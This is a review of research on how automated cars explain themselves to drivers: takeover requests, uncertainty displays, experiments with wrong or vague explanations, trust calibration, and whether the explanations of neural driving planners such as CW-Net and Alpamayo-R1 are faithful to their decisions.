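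Average response times also leave out requests that drivers did not respond to, so a design that produced more missed takeovers could still look faster. In the saved data from 41 drivers, ten of the 164 requests (6%) got no response, and the paper does not report how many of the ten were in each group.

Drivers with the coloured versions also trusted the system more afterwards (3.69 out of 5 for red and 3.53 for blue, against 3.17 for sound alone) and had a clearer idea of their task, but they found the requests more stressful. Many of them did not know how often the automation had rescued them, so their trust may not have matched its abilities or their own performance.

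### Showing uncertainty before anything goes wrong

Showing drivers the agent's uncertainty can prepare them for a takeover before the agent requests one. In a 2013 driving study, Helldin and colleagues put seven bars in the instrument cluster, each for one level of the agent's uncertainty. Drivers with the bars took over faster than drivers without them, and could also spend more time on other tasks. The bars seem to have helped them decide when to watch the road.

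*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, by Beller and colleagues (2013), tested a symbol that appeared when the agent was uncertain. In a simulator, one group of drivers saw the symbol and the other did not. Both groups drove with more and less reliable automation while doing other tasks. The symbol increased the time to collision when the automation failed. Drivers who saw it also seemed to have better situation awareness and to understand better that the automation could fail.

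The same drivers trusted the automation more. They also had a larger safety margin when it failed, so the extra trust does not seem to have made them complacent.

*Automation transparency* (Kunze et al., 2019) found that uncertainty information helped people calibrate their trust and become aware of the situation before it turned critical, and that it made their takeovers safer. People also adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty. But the visual display significantly increased workload and interfered with other tasks, whereas Helldin's drivers could do more of them. A display that people must keep checking draws their eyes away from a phone or a book, which may explain the difference. This interference matters less at Level 2 than at Level 3, because a Level 2 driver should not be reading anyway.

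The bars and the symbol do not show why the agent is uncertain, so a driver who sees six bars light up cannot tell whether the cause is fog, faded lane markings or a dirty camera. These results support telling drivers when the agent might fail, but they do not show whether adding a reason would help further. A direct test would compare minimum times to collision between drivers shown only the bars and drivers shown the bars with a word such as "Fog".

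### Failures without a request

If the agent misses a red light, the driver has to notice the problem without a takeover request. An uncertainty display can help if the agent's uncertainty rises before the agent fails.

Suppose the symbol lights up before 70 out of 100 failures and drivers then respond one second sooner. If they have come to depend on the symbol and respond two seconds later in the other 30 cases, the average response is still 0.1 seconds faster, even though those 30 failures have become considerably more dangerous. To detect this, researchers need to include some failures without the symbol and report the results for them separately.

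In a study of Level 2 driving by Pipkorn and colleagues, reviewed in *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023), some drivers hit an object even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. They may have seen the object and assumed that the agent had detected it too. A display of detected objects could correct that assumption. Li and colleagues tested such a display, though with an agent that made no mistakes.

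### Drivers who let the car swerve

Britten and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the agent handles a hazard correctly and the driver does best not to intervene. In simulator studies, drivers required to intervene during an automated emergency lane change tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit the obstacle.

The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, sat at the wheel of a Ford that seemed to drive itself while an experimenter steered from the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, they moved to a test track, where a vehicle in front revealed a cardboard box. The Ford either braked or swerved moderately, at about 0.3 g. Of the 34 drivers with available video, 11 reached for the steering wheel and only two took over, both safely, by pressing the brake.

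Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the system enough not to intervene, but they did not measure trust. They rely on earlier studies in which drivers with more trust took over later or not at all. Those studies suggest that trust can lead to inaction, but several other things could also explain why these participants did not intervene.

The participants knew that the experimenter behind them had a second set of controls for emergencies, so they may have been trusting the experimenter rather than the system. The researchers had told them that they did not need to watch the road in this mode and that they would experience every manoeuvre the system could perform during the laps on the track. Twelve of the 34 were looking away from the road when the manoeuvre began. A driver who has not yet seen the box may sit still for a moment out of surprise or confusion.

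Inaction is only weak evidence of trust. Suppose 95% of trusting drivers would leave the controls alone, and so would 85% of doubtful drivers who know there is a second driver. Each person who does nothing then raises the odds of trust by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1. A short questionnaire after the manoeuvre would have given the researchers better evidence, as would a comparison group that knew of no second driver.

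The event was also less urgent than the 1.5 seconds that Britten and colleagues report between the car and the box when the manoeuvre began. They also give a distance of about 78 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, which works out to 3.9 seconds. The longer time must be closer to correct, because a car braking at 0.3 g needs about 68 metres to stop from that speed.

This affects their comparison with a simulator study by Becker and colleagues, in which 15.7% to 25.5% of drivers intervened when the automation braked hard for a car that had cut in. Two out of 34 is 6%, but with so few drivers the true rate could be as high as 20%. The difference may come from the milder manoeuvre, the second driver or chance.

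The Ford did not explain its manoeuvre. A brief "Obstacle ahead" might have calmed the drivers who reached for the wheel, and would have told those looking away what was happening. The message would be most useful if drivers also learned to notice when it was missing, since a car that failed to detect the box would not give it. An experiment on this would need both hazards that the agent detects and hazards that it misses.

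### Results for each measure

No experiment here shows that giving drivers a reason, as distinct from an early warning or an instruction, made a takeover faster or safer. The large reviews don't show this either. A meta-analysis of 129 studies, cited by Wiehr and colleagues, found that takeover times were shorter in urgent situations and longer when drivers had been using a tablet or similar device, but these are effects of the situation, not of what the car said. The recent simulator study that gave drivers seven seconds' notice also varied traffic and side tasks, not explanations.

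| Measure | Effect of the information | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Shorter with uncertainty bars, and with lights plus an instruction; no clear gain from reasons | Helldin and colleagues; el Jouhri and colleagues; Taylor and colleagues |
| Minimum time to collision | Longer with an uncertainty symbol and with early advice on the manoeuvre; reasons untested | Beller and colleagues; an earlier study that Wiehr and colleagues cite |
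| Steering and braking quality | Unclear for reasons | Taylor and colleagues, with drives in a fixed order |
| Missed takeovers | Unknown | El Jouhri and colleagues do not break them down by group |
| Understanding | Higher by drivers' own account; better situation awareness with uncertainty displays, but not with abstract information in the request | Körber and colleagues; Beller and colleagues; Kunze and colleagues; Colley and colleagues |
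| Workload | Higher with one uncertainty display; time pressure lowest with an early notice that gave no reason | Kunze and colleagues; Wiehr and colleagues |

In Wang's experiment with adaptive agents, drivers who received more information may have braked or steered later, which is the only sign of harm to response times. This possible delay and the participant who forgot to take over are reasons to keep the takeover request short and leave the explanation until the car is under control.

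## Experiments with wrong and misleading explanations

In most simulator experiments, the researchers write the car's explanations to be true. One exception was the experiment with in-vehicle robots, where half the drivers heard false information a third of the time. A real agent will sometimes misread the road or misreport its reasons. Whether the driver can notice an error depends on what kind it is.

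| Explanation | Example | Can the driver catch the error by looking at the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong reason | The car brakes for a pedestrian and announces a cyclist | Yes |
| Wrong action, true reason | The car pulls out into oncoming traffic and announces that it is overtaking a slow lorry, which is indeed why it pulled out | Yes, but the message draws attention to the lorry |
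| Reason too vague to reveal an error | The agent takes a pedestrian for a cyclist and announces a "road user" | No |
| Plausible reason unconnected with the decision | The agent slows because its map has an outdated speed limit, and the display reads "Slowing for bend" just before a real bend | No |

The message about the lorry is faithful but leaves out what matters most. The message about the bend is unfaithful, and an engineer would need the agent's records to discover this. Experiments with scripted messages can't really test unfaithful explanations, because a scripted car makes no decision for the message to misrepresent.

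### A pedestrian announced as a cyclist

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong reasons on 232 people in the United States, the sample in which people with more prior trust also gave higher ratings. Their mean age was 23.6, and almost three quarters were women. They watched videos online of a simulated driverless car in situations such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or a flat tyre at high speed. Each person saw nine scenes of 10 to 30 seconds, and saw each scene three times. The car drove identically every time, but its spoken and written explanation changed:

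- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road", while the car was in fact braking for a pedestrian.

After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control.

| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
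|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were significant (p < 0.001). Kaufman and colleagues had not expected confidence in the driving to fall, since the driving never changed. Whether that loss of confidence was justified depends on how the car produces its explanations. If they come from the same perception system that steers the car, a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist has misidentified the pedestrian, and some doubt about its driving is reasonable. If separate software writes the explanations, the driving may be fine. Participants could not know which kind of system they were judging. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the driving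 and explanation systems, but concede that these could mislead people if the systems are connected.

They also advise designers to get the description of the action right before the reason, mainly on the basis of participants' written comments. The ratings don't support this advice. A wrong reason alone lowered confidence by 1.48 points, and adding a wrong action lowered it by only another 0.84. A first error may lower confidence more than a second, whichever part is wrong, and no version paired a wrong action with a correct reason. Participants also rated the accuracy of the two parts as about equally important (3.96 and 3.91 out of 5).

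According to the abstract, severity and potential harm made errors more damaging. This holds in one comparison, among the videos with a wrong action, where satisfaction and confidence fell by almost another half point if the announced action would have caused a crash. But a wrong reason reduced comfort *less* in scenes that people considered dangerous and more in scenes they considered difficult to drive. Danger and difficulty were strongly correlated (r = 0.69), and a statistical model that includes both can easily give them opposite effects that would not recur with other scenes.

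Every version of the experiment included an explanation, so the results can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Kaufman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that designers who are not confident in their explanations should perhaps leave them out.

### Vague words for a misread road

A designer could avoid such losses of confidence by making the car's explanations less precise. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 39 people wear a virtual-reality headset and ride as passengers on three trips of about four to six minutes each. On one ride, the car used vague words. It called traffic lights "traffic signs", pedestrians "road users", and everything else that moved a "vehicle". The explanations on the other two rides were specific. On one of these rides, only one of 22 explanations was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24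 were wrong. For example, the car moved off at a green light and said the light was switched off.

All three cars drove correctly. The vague explanations would have been the same however often the system confused a van with a car, so the vague ride can represent a car with either good or bad perception. Comparing it with the ride full of errors shows how passengers react when explanations reveal a faulty car's mistakes rather than hide them.

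| Measure | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (out of 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (out of 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (out of 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses for feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were more anxious when the explanations contained many errors than when they were vague (p = 0.003), and they wanted to take over more (p = 0.017). They also felt less safe, but that difference was not significant. Perceived safety was almost identical with vague explanations and with specific explanations containing one error. The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when errors were few. The journal version, *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), corrects this and claims only that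 vague explanations did not make people feel safer.

An earlier report, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), almost certainly uses data from two of the same three rides. It has the same number of participants and identical averages, and it gives average ranks above 2, which is impossible when people rank only two rides. It found that participants had a stronger wish to take over when the explanations were specific than when they were vague (p = 0.037). The later paper multiplies each p-value by three to correct for the number of rides, which would raise this one to 0.11. It is therefore uncertain whether specific wording by itself makes people want to take over.

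Passengers' comments show that vague explanations can both reassure and unsettle people. One passenger felt less anxious because words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to have "a better understanding of the surroundings". Another began to doubt the car's correct decisions because it never mentioned the colour of the lights.

The paradox in the title is that transparency can make people more anxious. That anxiety is a drawback for passengers, who can't do anything about a misread light, but a supervising driver can intervene and should probably watch a car more closely if it mistakes a green light for a broken one.

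### More trust without more understanding

Critics of explanations argue that they can make people trust an agent more without helping them understand it. The argument has three premises:

1. People take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it says.
2. An agent can explain itself just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.
3. The person has too little time or knowledge to check the explanation.

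If all three hold, an explanation raises trust about as much when the agent is wrong as when it is right.

Support for the first premise comes mostly from research outside driving. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence without judging their content. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews studies of "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but give no information, such as "Braking because the car needs to brake". Some found that these explanations increased trust in the system or agreement with it, but in one study the effect appeared only when people thought a human had written the explanation.

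Kaufman's participants, however, did pay attention to content, because a wrong reason halved their satisfaction. The third premise also looked weak in that experiment, since anyone could see that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian. Kaufman and colleagues argue that driving differs from fields such as medicine, where it takes an expert to spot a wrong explanation. Their argument doesn't apply to the car that slows for an outdated speed limit, because the driver can see the bend that the message mentions and has no reason to question it.

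The second premise fails when explanations are faithful and specific, because such explanations can reveal the agent's mistakes. For example, the agent might announce a red light where there is only a shop sign.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a medical-imaging experiment in which participants couldn't easily check the model's outputs. They were about equally confident in correct outputs with or without explanations, but their confidence in wrong outputs tended to rise as more explanation was given. The explanations therefore made it harder to tell good advice from bad.

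*Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (2025) looked for the same effect in driving. Its 34 participants watched eight clips of about 20 seconds from real rides with Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In four clips, the car made a mistake, such as turning left in front of oncoming traffic. Participants rated how appropriate the car's behaviour was from −2 to +2. The average rating for the four mistakes was 0.56 with an explanation and −0.14 without one.

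This fits the argument, but the evidence is weak. The explained and unexplained clips showed different mistakes, and people tolerated some mistakes far more than others. The paper gives no significance test for explanations on these four clips alone. It also reports at least one impossible figure, an average need to intervene of −2.06 with explanations, on a scale whose lowest value is −2.

The same participants sorted 24 printed statements about automated driving, half of them false. They believed 40% of the bare statements and 71% of those that described how something works. Again, the two kinds of statement made different claims, so some claims may have been more believable in themselves.

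### When trust should fall

Defenders of explanations can reply that revealing an agent's errors lowers trust that was too high. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations that showed where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance on it. On this view, the passengers' anxiety during the ride full of errors was reasonable.

The reply works only if errors in the explanations predict errors in the driving. Suppose an agent misnames the object ahead in 40% of cases where it is about to drive wrongly, and in 5% of cases where it is about to drive correctly. A wrong name then multiplies the odds of a driving error by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and the driver should get ready to brake. If both rates were 5%, a wrong name would not change the odds. In the experiments by Kaufman and Omeiza, the driving was correct after every wrong explanation, so the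 wrong explanations did not predict driving errors. Participants who lost confidence were mistaken about these cars, although they might have been right about a real one.

Trust can also be too low. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested AI advice in tasks other than driving. When people's trust was low, supporting explanations reduced their rejection of good advice by 13–31%. In two of the three task settings, explanations shown all the time reduced inappropriate reliance only when trust was low, which suggests that people relied on the explanations too much at other times. A car could show supporting explanations only to drivers with low trust, but it would first need a way to detect that their doubts were unfounded.

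### Telling calibration from persuasion

Researchers can't separate warranted from unwarranted trust by asking a general question such as "How much do you trust this car?" *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that many studies nevertheless measure trust this way. To test calibration, researchers need to use an agent that sometimes fails, and to report people's responses to its failures separately.

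*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts how often people follow or override correct and wrong AI advice on car-sale listings. In an automated car, following the agent means leaving the controls alone. The figures below, invented for an agent that is right in 85% of cases, show why the separate counts matter.

| Driver's response | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
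|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the controls alone when the agent is right | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Leaves the controls alone when the agent is wrong | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| Responds correctly overall | 74.0% | 84.5% | 82.8% |

The persuasive explanation has the best overall score, even though drivers who hear it miss three quarters of the agent's failures. Because the agent is usually right, almost anything that discourages drivers from intervening improves the average. This distortion grows as the agent becomes more reliable. The middle row therefore matters most. An explanation that calibrates trust should lower that figure without lowering the one above it much. Kaufman's and Omeiza's experiments cannot supply the middle row because their cars were meant to drive correctly throughout.

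A placebic explanation, such as "Braking because the car needs to brake", would make a useful comparison. If it raises trust as much as "Braking for a pedestrian", the extra trust doesn't come from the information. Researchers can also test understanding directly. *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises an earlier chess-puzzle study by the same researchers, in which people did significantly better on tests after informative explanations than after placebic ones. Similarly, researchers could pause a driving simulation and ask the driver what the agent had detected and what it would do next. To check whether the false reason about the bend misled drivers, researchers could ask them to predict the car's speed on a straight road with the same outdated limit. Drivers who believed the message would expect the car to keep its speed.

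### Watching a video and sitting at the wheel

Video studies are better at showing which errors people can notice than which ones they would notice while driving. Someone rating a 20-second clip knows that a question is coming and has nothing else to do, whereas a supervising driver may have heard the same voice for an hour and stopped listening. If attentive viewers miss an error, a distracted driver will probably miss it too, but drivers may also miss errors that viewers catch.

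Errors were also unrealistically frequent in Kaufman's experiment. Two thirds of the explanations were wrong, and participants could compare them with the correct version of the same scene. A driver who hears one wrong explanation in a month may dismiss it as a glitch, or may be so used to correct ones that they don't notice it.

Ratings also can't replace measurements of what drivers do, such as braking. When Kaufman's participants said they would rather take control, they did not have to decide within two seconds or face the consequences. In the experiment with in-vehicle robots, drivers noticed the inaccurate ones but still refused very few takeover requests. Omeiza's passengers could only report wanting to take over, because the simulator did not let them do so. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception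 in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, recruited 270 people to compare rational explanations, emotional explanations and no explanation, but collected only ratings of, for example, trust and perceived risk after simulated videos.

Li, Gao and colleagues use a more suitable design in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*. Participants supervise a Level 3 car in a driving simulator while its software faces adversarial attacks, deliberate manipulations meant to make it misread the road. The researchers vary the car's reliability, the type of attack and whether drivers get explanations, and measure takeovers and situation awareness. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations seems to depend on the type of attack.

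## Benchmark and test-track studies of neural driving systems that explain themselves

To test whether explanations are faithful, researchers need an agent that makes its own decisions, unlike the scripted cars in the experiments with wrong explanations. Many newer driving agents make decisions using neural networks trained on recorded driving. Researchers have tried two ways of making such a network explain itself in a real car. One forces the network to choose its path based on a short list of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The other has the network write a sentence giving its reasons before it plans the path.

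### No rules to trace

Kridalukmana could trace a stop to the line of code that tested for a red light, but a learned planner has no such line. Engineers train it by adjusting its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until it plans paths similar to those of good drivers. Large planners have several billion weights.

Software could still retrace the exact calculation behind a stop, but the trace would list billions of multiplications, because nearly every weight takes part in every decision. No single multiplication stands for "the light is red", because the network spreads information about the light over many numbers that also carry information about other things. Component-based and process-based explanations both require someone to have given each part or rule a meaning. Nobody has done this for the network, so even its engineers may not know why the car braked on an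 empty road.

The words therefore have to come from somewhere else. They can still be faithful, provided that the decision really depends on them.

### A planner that chooses by concepts

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. *Nature* published a later version of the study in September 2026.

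The base planner worked in three steps. A trajectory generator proposed several possible paths for the car. A scene encoder condensed the sensor data into a list of numbers. A reward layer then used these numbers to score each path. The scores served only to rank the paths, and the car followed the one with the highest score.

CW-Net keeps the generator and the encoder but replaces the reward layer with two new parts. A concept classifier gives each candidate path a score for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". A new reward layer then sees only these concept scores and turns them into a single reward. The car takes path i*, where

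i* = argmax R(C(zᵢ)).

Here zᵢ is the encoded scene combined with candidate path i, C is the concept classifier, R is the new reward layer, and argmax picks the candidate with the highest reward.

The encoder's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the two new parts. The classifier can therefore use only what the original planner already extracted from the scene, so it can't identify cyclists if the encoder ignores them. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports a training set of 130 million scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the driving decisions of existing planners. The preprint and *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account of the *Nature* study by one of its senior authors at Motional, both report a difference in driving performance of about 1% or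 less.

Computer scientists call this kind of design a concept bottleneck. It makes a model predict the concepts in an image and then use them for its final prediction, as MIT News explains in an article on another project.

The table works through one choice with invented scores and weights. For simplicity, the reward is a weighted sum.

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car keeps going | Score if the car brakes |
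|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Close to cyclist | −4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Making progress | +2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward | | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Braking has the higher reward, so the car brakes. If the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" were zero on both paths, the rewards would be 1.4 for continuing and −0.2 for braking, and the car would continue. The car therefore brakes because of that concept, which anyone with access to the network can check by changing the score and recalculating the rewards.

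The cyclist had no influence on this choice because its score is the same on both paths, lowering both rewards by 0.4. If the score were 0.9 on both, the car would still make the same choice, but a display that lists active concepts would now show "close to cyclist". The driver could reasonably conclude that the car was braking for the cyclist. A better display would list the concepts that favour the chosen path over the next best one, which in this example include the stopped vehicle but not the cyclist.

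### Three stops on a test track

Motional tested CW-Net in a robotaxi on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. The preprint describes three cases, involving parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist.

The car repeatedly stopped near a cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which ruled out that explanation but did not reveal the actual cause. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The driver could use the display to predict the next stop, and Tomov reports that it also helped the researchers fix the fault.

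The car also stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the concepts showed that it had not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking cut in. Tomov adds that other parts of the car had detected the cyclist correctly, but the planner did not base its decisions on that. After seeing the display, the driver became justifiably more cautious around the cyclist.

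A supervising driver needs this kind of warning. Each successful stop would have increased the driver's trust in a planner that was about to hit someone, but the display lowered that trust before anything went wrong. In the experiments with scripted errors, people instead lost confidence in cars that were driving correctly.

The evidence from the track is thin. The accounts of the cone and the cyclist each describe a single safety driver, a professional whose job is to notice odd behaviour. No comparison driver met the same stops without the display, and such a driver might have grown cautious anyway. The planner was an early experimental one with notable gaps, as Tomov acknowledges, so the explanations had more to reveal than they might with a better planner.

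In the preprint's online study of 120 participants, average ratings in the two conditions were 3.37 and 5.46. The difference is substantial, but average ratings do not show what share of people would have predicted the car's next move correctly. The participants were also at a screen and had no other task.

MIT News and Tomov describe broader evidence for the *Nature* version. Motional also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas, and MIT News mentions more than one online study based on real driving situations there. CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of the car's behaviour. Neither account gives participant numbers or scores, so the preprint remains the source for exact results.

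### When the label is wrong

The preprint reports a recall of 77% and a precision of 23% for the concepts. For every 100 moments when a concept applies, the classifier correctly reports 77. Only 23% of its reports are right, however, so it also reports the concept about 258 times when it does not apply.

Precision is low partly because the concepts are rare. If a concept applies 1% of the time, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% lowers precision to 23%. For a driver who sees every report, about three in four would still be wrong. MIT News describes the explanations as accurate but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the published version does better.

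A wrong label can still be useful. In the cone case, the car stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there, and the display showed the false detection. The reward layer uses the same concept scores as the display, so a false "approaching stopped vehicle" label reveals an error in the scores used for planning. A driver who sees the label and an empty road learns that the car may brake unnecessarily. But a driver who sees hundreds of false labels, most of which do not change the car's path, will probably stop looking at the display.

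A missing label is harder to interpret. The classifier misses 23% of real instances, so when "close to cyclist" is absent, the classifier may have missed it by chance in this scene, or the planner may always overlook cyclists. Repeated stops on the track helped to distinguish between these explanations, but a driver on an ordinary road may meet the cyclist only once.

A concept score can also carry information not covered by its label. Suppose the classifier gives "close to cyclist" a score of 0.30 on dry roads and 0.35 on wet ones. The reward layer could learn to reward slowing down at 0.35, so the car would slow down because of rain. Its choice would still depend on the concept scores, but the explanation would wrongly give the cyclist as the cause. Researchers could test for this by changing the weather in a simulated scene and checking which scores change.

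### What causal faithfulness covers

MIT News and Tomov call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. The design supports this claim for the choice among candidate paths. The reward layer has no direct access to the scene, so any difference in reward must come from a difference in concept scores. Kridalukmana's Bayesian network doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness, because it sits beside the program and has no influence on the car.

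But a car can stop for reasons that have nothing to do with this choice. The preprint's cases include several of them.

| Case | What stopped the car or chose its path | Did the concept scores determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | CW-Net's choice of path | Yes |
| Parked vehicles | The original reward layer, with the concepts computed in parallel | No |
| Cyclist | Emergency braking | No |
| A fourth case, which the researchers dropped | The trajectory generator | No |

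According to a footnote in the preprint, the researchers used a variant in the parked-vehicles case in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original planner. The concepts may have described the planner's view of the scene well, but in that drive, like Kridalukmana's network, they did not affect the driving decision.

The fourth case shows another limit. If the generator proposes only paths that brake, the car will brake whatever the concept scores are. CW-Net can explain why the planner chose one braking path over another, but not why the generator proposed no path that kept going. Leaving out this case was reasonable for a study of how the planner chooses among paths, but drivers still experience such stops and can't tell from the driver's seat which part of the system caused them.

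Of the four cases, therefore, only in the cone case did the car stop because of a choice that the concepts determined. Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it" is too broad, since his own account attributes the stop for the cyclist to the backup system. The display described the planner accurately to the driver but did not explain the braking. A message such as "Emergency braking" whenever the backup takes over would be simple to add and would have revealed the problem at the first stop.

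CW-Net keeps the original model's encoder but replaces the part that makes the choice, so the claim that it leaves the original model unchanged also needs qualifying. Its explanations are faithful to the new planner. The two planners' average driving measures are within 1% of each other, but they could still choose differently in rare situations. That possibility matters to engineers who want to use CW-Net to diagnose the original planner, though not to a driver whose car runs CW-Net.

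### Models that write out their reasons

A list of concepts can't express much. It can include "approaching stopped vehicle", but not that the car is moving left because a lorry blocks the right side of the lane. A vision-language-action model, which produces text and a planned path from camera images, can write the second explanation as a sentence.

The London company Wayve has built two models that use language. LINGO-1 (2023) commented on the driving but did not control the car. LINGO-2 (2024) both comments and drives. Combining the two in one model allows the words to affect the car's path, but does not ensure that they do.

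In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA describes in more detail how it trained such a model. The company first had to create suitable explanations, because existing datasets were full of vague advice to "be cautious" and irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather. Some explanations also cited events that happened after the decision, because the people or software writing them had watched the whole clip.

NVIDIA's annotators start from a moment about half a second before the recorded car changes its behaviour. They watch the two seconds before that moment and list the things that might matter. After making the list, they see the next six seconds and choose the car's decision from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for steering. Finally, they write a sentence that links the decision to the relevant causes. NVIDIA calls the result a chain of causation. One of its rules is to name the immediate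 cause. If the car stops behind another car at a red light, the explanation should cite the car in front, not the light. An agent that followed this rule would avoid giving a driver false confidence that it can read traffic lights.

People write or check only about a tenth of the labels, and language models such as GPT-5 write the rest. NVIDIA also graded the labels with GPT-5, which answered true-or-false questions about them. Its answers matched human judgement 92% of the time. Labels written as structured sentences scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

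These sentences still give an observer's reasons, since neither an annotator nor GPT-5 has access to what the recorded driver was thinking. The model trained on them did not make the decisions they describe, and it learns to write what a careful observer would have written about the scene. This stage of training does not make its explanations accurate about the model itself, though they may describe the road correctly.

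### How the sentence reaches the steering

NVIDIA trains the model in three stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the car's path as 128 symbols, one for acceleration and one for curvature at each of 64 points over about six seconds. In the second, it learns to imitate the labelled sentences and the recorded paths. In the third, it generates its own sentences and paths and is rewarded for good reasoning, a good path and agreement between the two.

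In the car, the model writes its sentence first. A separate decoder then refines random numbers into a smooth path in ten steps, using the camera images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder has access at every layer to everything the language model has stored about the images, the motion, the prompt and the text. The sentence is therefore one of several inputs, and the path need not depend on it.

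The difference from CW-Net can be written in terms of probability. Alpamayo works as

P(text, path | scene) = P(text | scene) × P(path | text, scene).

The scene appears in the last term, so it can influence the path without going through the text. In the strictest kind of faithful model, the last term would be P(path | text), and the text would have to contain everything the path depends on.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use a chain of this strict kind to define faithful reasoning. Their definition is too strict for a real car. Text such as "slow for the pedestrian" does not specify where the kerb is, so the decoder also needs the images. It is more reasonable to require that the text determine which manoeuvre the car makes, while the images supply the details.

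NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning on difficult cases than a version that predicts only paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The third stage of training improved agreement between reasons and actions by 37%. Foutter and colleagues would call this functional reasoning, or reasoning that improves the driving. These gains are not evidence that the explanation on a given trip gives the real cause of the car's action, because learning to write explanations could have improved how the model perceives scenes even if the decoder does not use the text.

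### Changing the words while the road stays the same

If a driving model's written reasoning affects the path it plans, changing that reasoning should change the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version and the same images. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, negated the decision, rewrote it to give a different decision, or substituted the decision from another scene.

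Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit is

effect = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase,

where the shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras.

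| Model | How the text can reach the path | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Through a summary that the planner reads, not the text itself | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | The same model writes the text and then the path | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | The decoder reads the text and the images | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | The decoder reads the text and the images | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

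ORION was tested on different driving scenes from the other three. Its negative value means that reversing the decision in the text moved the path slightly less than paraphrasing the text did. Removing AutoVLA's text affected it more than changing the text's meaning, and this was also true on the scenes used for ORION. For these two models, having some text mattered more than its content.

In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the text made almost no difference, but all three edits that changed the decision moved the path by about 0.5 to 0.6 metres. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of the three. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the two versions is that 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, the reward-based third stage of training. NVIDIA's paper on R1 also describes this stage, so the R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested may be an earlier version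 than the paper's. The comparison is some evidence that rewarding agreement between words and actions makes the words affect the driving more.

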